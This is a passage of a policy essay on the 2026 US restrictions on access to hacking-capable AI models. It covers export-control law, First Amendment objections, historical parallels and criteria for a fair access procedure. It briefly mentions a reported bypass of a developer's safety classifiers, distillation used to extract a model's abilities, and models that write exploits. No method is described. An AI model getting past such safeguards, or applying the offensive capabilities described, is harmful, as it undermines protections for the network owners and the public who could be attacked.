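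In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as further evidence that BIS doesn't already have this power. The bill is fairly weak evidence, since lawmakers sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt about what the law means.

Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard essay responds that the rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make every conversation with a chatbot a release. A court might treat an organised distillation campaign differently,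 but that would support controls on the people running it, not on all foreigners.

The directive also does not match the powers Lutnick cited. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers the risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using that power to restrict people from every country.

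Members of the House wrote to Commerce on 18 June with questions about this new use of export controls. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

No court has decided whether the directive was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Its complaint, quoted by War on the Rocks, argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could therefore use the same theory again, and another company would have to choose between obeying and spending months in court with its model offline.

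### The free speech dispute

Even if export law covered hosted models, the First Amendment might limit how the Commerce Department could use that law. EFF, a digital rights group, challenged export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish that computer code is a form of speech. It argues that people need access to language models to express themselves.

In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher had already concluded that restricting API access would be a prior restraint. American courts rarely allow prior restraints, in which the government prevents speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher thought the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a language model, but not the model's weights.

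The encryption cases help most when someone wants to publish code. Anthropic was selling a service and kept Fable's code and weights private, so a court might see the directive as regulating a product. The directive's breadth is also a problem for the government, because blocking working exploits is much easier to defend than stopping a foreign student in Ohio from asking for help with a history essay.

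Switching to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which also lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners, might not have helped. That law exempts "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable and its outputs fall within the exemption.

### Emergency response or de facto licensing?

Officials had some reason to act quickly. If they believed that a foreign intelligence service could reach Mythos's hacking abilities through Fable, a public consultation would have given that service months to use them. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that concerns about unauthorised Chinese access contributed to the decision. The controls lasted only 18 days, and Lutnick began to relax them after two weeks. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly criticises the administration's approach, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been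 legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

It is harder to show that the response was proportionate. Security experts such as Alex Stamos thought the reported bypass added little risk. Limiting the order to Chinese and Russian nationals might not have helped much, because Anthropic would still have had to check everyone's nationality. But Commerce could have asked Anthropic to temporarily block a wider range of cybersecurity requests, which it could have done through its classifiers. According to Sacks, the company had already refused to fix the problem. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention refusing, and neither side has published the correspondence that would settle it.

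Some critics suspected a political motive. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June directive. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as showing that the government was not singling Anthropic out. Officials who only wanted to punish Anthropic had no reason to delay its main rival, so retaliation is a less likely explanation than it first seemed, and a general policy of approving releases is a more likely one. The government still treated the companies differently, since OpenAI received a request before its launch and Anthropic received an order after its own.

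GPT-5.6 is also better evidence of de facto licensing than Fable 5. The June directive imposed an actual licence requirement on exports, under a claimed legal power. Officials cited no such power for GPT-5.6, yet they reportedly approved both its first customers and its wider release. Hyperdimensional notes that Dean Ball predicted this when Trump signed the executive order.

The White House says OpenAI was free to refuse. But OpenAI had just seen Commerce force its competitor's best models off the market, which the Center for American Progress considers an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI had started working with the administration on the release before the directive, so fear can't fully explain its cooperation. Only a company that declined such a request and released its model anyway would show how voluntary the process is.

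Officials gave no public criteria for choosing the first 20 companies or ending the restriction. That is a bigger problem than the delay, since a short period of government testing before a release can be a sensible precaution and OpenAI's customers waited only 13 days. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders couldn't easily detect it if it did. The pending bills would put some limits on emergency orders but might not stop a company from agreeing to an informal request.

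## Who should be entitled to restricted capabilities?

Officials published no criteria when they approved the first customers for GPT-5.6, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had chosen well. Judging such a choice requires some view of what entitles a person or organisation to a restricted capability.

### Five grounds for a claim

People who argue about access appeal to at least five grounds:

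- Need: the applicant, or someone who depends on them, would be much worse off without the capability.
- Competence: the applicant can use it well and keep it secure.
- Accountability: if the applicant misuses it, someone can find them and make them answer for it.
- Equal standing: people in the same position should get the same treatment, so a refusal needs a reason that would apply to anyone.
- The interests of people exposed to the risk: most of those whom an attack could harm will never apply for access, but they have a stake in who gets it.

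Suppose three applicants want a model that can write exploits. A small hospital's only security officer is trying to protect the old machines in its operating theatres. A large bank has hundreds of security staff. An independent researcher works from home, looking for flaws in free software that thousands of companies use.

| | Hospital security officer | Large bank | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
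| Need | High, with little money for other defences | Real, but the bank can buy other defences | Low for the researcher, high for people who use the software |
| Competence | Limited | High | High, if the track record is genuine |
| Accountability | A known employer, but nobody to supervise the work | Regulators, contracts and money to pay damages | A name and a reputation |
| Who else is exposed | Patients | Customers and other banks | Users of the software everywhere |

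The hospital ranks first on need and the bank ranks first on accountability. The researcher may rank as high as the bank on competence. The access programmes mostly test competence and accountability because applicants can document both, so they tend to favour the bank, which probably has the least to gain.

Granting access by need alone would be worse, though, because thieves could take over the hospital's account more easily than the bank's and then use the model against other hospitals. But the hospital's claim is to protection, which it can get without access to the model. Someone else could run the model and send the officer a list of flaws and fixes.

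That solution wouldn't work for the researcher, who needs to ask questions that no product designer thought of. Here competence conflicts with accountability. OpenAI accepts only organisations for Daybreak Red, partly because an employer can supervise its staff. But having an employer is only a rough sign of being supervised, and a careful researcher could reasonably ask why a careless company qualifies. Equal standing entitles the researcher to another way to qualify, such as accepting closer monitoring, but not to access itself.

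The interests of people exposed to misuse can favour either wider or narrower access. A hospital's patients are safer if defenders have good tools and less safe if attackers get them. In cybersecurity, this often supports wide access for defensive work. In biology, a single misuse could kill people on every continent, so the interests of those exposed can outweigh even one laboratory's strong need for access.

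### Developers, governments and independent bodies

A developer knows its own model best, because it runs the tests and can watch how customers use their access. It knows much less about which small hospital provides the only emergency care for miles. It also sells the access it rations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Axios also noted that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from hacking tools while keeping those tools from attackers. A rejected applicant can complain or try a competitor, but usually has no legal right to the service. A developer can serve customers in most countries, but only with its own models and only while its home government allows it.

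Governments have intelligence about attackers that companies lack, and they can impose rules on every developer in the country. But expertise in one agency doesn't always reach the others. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 10 June, in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, that technology leaders in federal agencies had no clear direction on how to get Mythos or use it on their networks.

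Governments have conflicts of interest too. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered under Trump's executive order, but the agency also exploits software flaws to spy on foreign targets. It could benefit from seeing a new hacking ability before the people who would patch the flaws do.

In principle, voters, legislatures and courts can hold officials to account, but only if officials admit to making the decision. In July two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval. The White House again denied approving releases. An applicant can't easily appeal a decision that nobody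 admits to making. Foreign applicants have even less recourse, since they can't vote in US elections.

An independent or professional body could vet people for several companies, much as a medical board licenses doctors whichever hospital employs them. It wouldn't profit from selling access, and other countries might trust it more than a US agency. But professionals may want to keep newcomers out or protect their field from any restriction. The body also couldn't see a company's usage logs unless the company shared them, and it would have no power over a company that ignored it.

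RUSI wants developers, evaluators and governments to agree on shared access standards. Without them, each company negotiates with its government alone, and a company that has just been labelled a security risk is in no position to refuse. Because standards bodies are slow, RUSI proposes starting with a common vocabulary and published criteria for reviews and trusted status, and leaving formal standards for later.

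None of these deciders does well on all four of expertise, conflicts of interest, accountability and reach, which is a good reason to divide the work. The law could set the limits, an independent body could check credentials and hear appeals, and developers could run the models and watch for misuse. But each could then blame the others for a bad decision.

### Atomic secrets and *The Progressive*

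Governments and scientists have argued before about who may have dangerous knowledge. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing nuclear material, and on using that material for energy. This information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government, until officials declassify it.

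In 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, about how a hydrogen bomb works. He said all of it came from unclassified sources. The Department of Energy asked the magazine to remove the technical passages, and the government sued when the editors refused.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication of an article containing technical details about nuclear weapons. He saw no reason why the public needed those details to debate nuclear policy. His main argument was the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but people could correct that error later, whereas wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war.

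People make the same argument for restricting AI in biology. The argument is strong when the danger is likely, but it can justify almost any restriction if the imagined harm is bad enough. Warren guarded against this by also requiring the harm to be direct and immediate.

The restriction lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he replied in a classified opinion that its editors weren't allowed to read. Another newspaper then published a letter in which Charles Hansen, a private citizen, disclosed the secret. The government dropped its case, and the article came out in November.

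The comparison with AI fails because the article contained only facts. Warren accepted that the article probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need advanced industry and a team of resourceful scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. An AI model can supply some of the scientists' skill and labour, and in cybersecurity it may need no industry. Warren also thought it took expertise to pick out the relevant facts from public sources and ask the right questions. A model can do this for someone who lacks the expertise and patience.

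This makes a stronger case for restricting AI than for censoring an article. AI restrictions may also remain more effective after a leak. Once newspapers had printed the secret, no court could undo the disclosure. If someone leaks an exploit that a hosted model wrote, other people get that exploit but not the ability to write more. A leak of the model's weights would be much more like the article's publication, because other people would get that ability too.

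### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists often use ferrets to study how flu might spread between people. Both teams wanted to publish their methods.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December the board recommended publishing them without the details that would let others repeat the work. It had no legal authority to enforce this (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The board's chair said it didn't mean to keep the information from people with a legitimate need to know, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

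The journals *Science* and *Nature* agreed in principle, provided that the government created a way to send the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 experts, who concluded that such a system was impractical and that the journals should publish everything. Butler notes in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that most of the experts were flu researchers. They knew the subject best, but their field also had the most to lose from restrictions. Many of their colleagues had already seen the papers.

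The board met again in March to consider revised versions and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers wouldn't enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding information they needed. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse and its benefits would be slow to arrive. The members were experts who had read the same papers and heard the same briefings, so expertise alone didn't settle the question.

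Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government, which treated sending the paper to *Science* as an export, so neither an American board nor an international meeting could have settled the matter for every country. The government granted a licence in April, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012), and the paper appeared in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement the next year, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds in 2015, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

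Later US policies focused on an earlier stage, requiring extra review before the government funds the riskiest experiments. Epstein notes that these policies don't cover privately funded research.

All 18 voting members of the board agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive findings with selected people. AI companies now have something close to this, because they can answer a verified virologist and refuse an anonymous user, whereas a journal has to print the same page for every reader. But nobody can review every answer a model might give in advance, the way an editor can read a whole paper before deciding what to remove. A model could also help a less skilled reader carry out a published method, so the board's judgement that a paper wasn't immediately dangerous might not hold for readers who have an AI assistant.

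### Exporting encryption

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Officials feared that foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their communications from American intelligence.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in California, invented an encryption method and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he would need a licence to export his paper and code because they counted as munitions. Under later rules, posting the code online also counted as an export. Bernstein sued in 1995.

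In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials "boundless discretion" over who could publish. Agencies had 90 days to decide on a licence, but could avoid this deadline by referring the application to the president. Appeals within the government had no firm deadline, and applicants couldn't challenge the final decision in court.

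The court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules itself. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), officials would still review products before sale, collect reports on exports, and control sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, militaries and countries of concern. Diffie and Landau wrote in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that the computer industry saw the new rules as a victory. People could now freely export most published source code, so the engineer Phil Karn let his lawsuit lapse, as he explains in *The Applied Cryptography Case*.

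Bernstein pursued his case until October 2003, when the court dismissed it. By then a government lawyer had promised that officials wouldn't enforce several parts of the rules, according to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003). Researchers had largely got what they wanted, but the case left them no binding appeals court decision to cite against later controls.

Encryption differs from AI in ways that weaken the comparison. Encryption mostly protects its users, and the government objected that it also protected the wrong people, whereas a hacking model can be used to break into a network as well as protect one. Bernstein also wanted to publish his own ideas, while most AI customers want to buy a service. The government argued that code deserved less protection because it could control a computer, and the majority replied that "one drop" of functionality shouldn't remove free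 speech protection. But a model that spends 15 hours breaking into a network does far more than express an idea.

In each of these disputes, more information became public than the people restricting it had wanted. But restrictions may succeed more often than these disputes suggest, because well-kept secrets don't lead to famous court cases. Warren pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, 26 years after the United States first exploded one. Secrecy may have helped keep that number low, though the difficulty of building the bomb surely did too.

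### Who has been left out in 2026

Access to a model can determine which security companies win customers. Suppose two firms sell code reviews and only one can use Mythos. That firm may find flaws that its rival misses and advertise those discoveries. Axios compared access with talent, data and infrastructure, long the main sources of advantage in the industry. In June the effect on competition was still a prediction, and nobody has published a good measurement since. The advantage also shrinks as more firms gain access, as they did when Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing.

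Firms outside the programmes have struggled to find out how to join the government's list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described "trusted partner" status, which brings early access to new models, as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". AI developers face a similar problem with the government's review framework, which is unpublished. A small developer that hasn't seen the rules can't prepare for a review. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the companies that have read the framework are big, and officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

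Smaller defenders are at a disadvantage even when a programme is open to them. They can't spend months lobbying for a place, and they have fewer certificates, references and security controls to show. Attackers can choose the weakest target, so this disadvantage matters most for organisations like small hospitals.

Some open-source foundations joined Project Glasswing, but many individual maintainers encountered Mythos mainly through the flaws other people found with it. They had to fix these flaws, often unpaid, and had no say in when the reports arrived.

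The June directive showed allied governments how quickly they could lose access. Some early users of Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to that older version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). ENISA helps defend 27 countries, so it would rank high on almost any measure of need.

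European leaders met Trump and AI executives at the G7 summit that month, but RUSI found that the meeting produced nothing conclusive on access. RUSI also expects the restrictions to strengthen calls for "AI sovereignty", which means countries building their own models so that Washington can't switch them off. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Such projects may be expensive and still leave a country dependent on foreign chips.

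Britain has fared less badly than some other allies because its AI Security Institute was allowed to test the Astra models. But that doesn't entitle British hospitals to use them.

### What the developers offer instead

Anthropic's main reply is to give more people Mythos's results without letting them prompt the model, as it does through Claude Security. This suits the hospital well. It also strengthens the security companies that Anthropic picks as partners, because the hospital has to buy the results from one of them or from Anthropic.

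In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for open-source software, after donating $4 million through Project Glasswing. The fund will give Claude usage credits to organisations that patch widely used projects, automate that work in ways other projects can copy, or try designs that prevent whole types of attack. Anthropic is starting with a few large grants.

Glasswing exposed a shortage of people to check and install fixes. Credits only partly help with this, because maintainers can't use them to pay living expenses, but they could save maintainers a great deal of time if they produce tested patches instead of more bug reports.

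OpenAI's stated preference for objective criteria supports equal standing, but the company still requires separate approval for its most capable cybersecurity models and decides who gets it.

### What would a fair procedure look like?

The *Bernstein* judges applied a test from a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship. Under that test, a government that requires permission before someone speaks must decide within a short, fixed time, and courts must be able to review the decision quickly. The censor, not the speaker, must go to court and prove that the restriction is justified.

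The test binds only governments, and it would be too generous to people applying for restricted capabilities. If Anthropic had to prove that applicants were dangerous before rejecting them, it would have to admit nearly all of them. It is reasonable to ask applicants to prove their identity and experience. The test makes more sense when officials stop a company from releasing a model to everyone, because that restriction affects millions of people whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

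A fair procedure for individual applicants would need at least five things.

A licensing scheme should publish its criteria so that people can prepare and can see whether the rules favour one group. Attackers will read them too, so a provider could publish the evidence it requires but keep its methods for detecting forgeries secret. Governments can also be open about their own access. RUSI notes that the EU's AI Office gets its power to examine models from a published law, whereas the US threshold is classified.

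Providers should also tell applicants why they were rejected. An applicant who learns that a registration number didn't match can correct it. If the reason involves intelligence or suspected fraud, the provider could name only the general category.

Appeals should go to someone who didn't make the original decision. Applying again isn't a substitute for an appeal, because the same reviewer may make the same mistake.

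Time limits matter because a late approval can be useless during an attack or an outbreak. Under De Mooy's rule for releases, a missed deadline usually lets the company go ahead. That wouldn't be safe for individual applications, because attackers could flood the queue and wait for automatic approval. A missed deadline should instead send the application to a second reviewer.

Finally, an outside auditor should check how the rules work in practice. The auditor could compare decisions on similar applicants, count mistaken rejections, and submit realistic test applications from small firms and foreign researchers. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper on Trump's executive order, makes a similar case for relying on "verifiable evidence" over "institutional faith".

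The existing programmes do best on published criteria and worst on outside audit:

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology | US trusted partner process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, in detail | In part | Yes | No |
| Reasons for refusal | General grounds published | No known commitment | No known commitment | No known commitment |
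| Appeal | Can reapply after seven days; an earlier version had an appeal form | No known independent appeal | No known independent appeal | None known |
| Time limits | Targets of two days or two weeks, but none for the top tier | No known deadline | No known deadline | 30 days for the government's first look, none for the partner stage |
| Outside audit of access decisions | None known | None known | None known | None known |

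Anthropic's programme does best overall, though its time limits are only targets. Anthropic is less transparent about the evidence it wants for its life sciences programme. The auditors that both companies have agreed to hire could fill the gap in the last row, but only if their work covers access decisions.

The application process is weakest where the government is most involved. Anthropic's top cybersecurity tier is the only one in which officials help review every application, and the only one without a target date for a decision. Officials may need longer to consider who should be allowed to test attacks on a power grid. They could still set a deadline, even a long one, and tell rejected applicants whether the problem was their identity, their security or something officials can't discuss.
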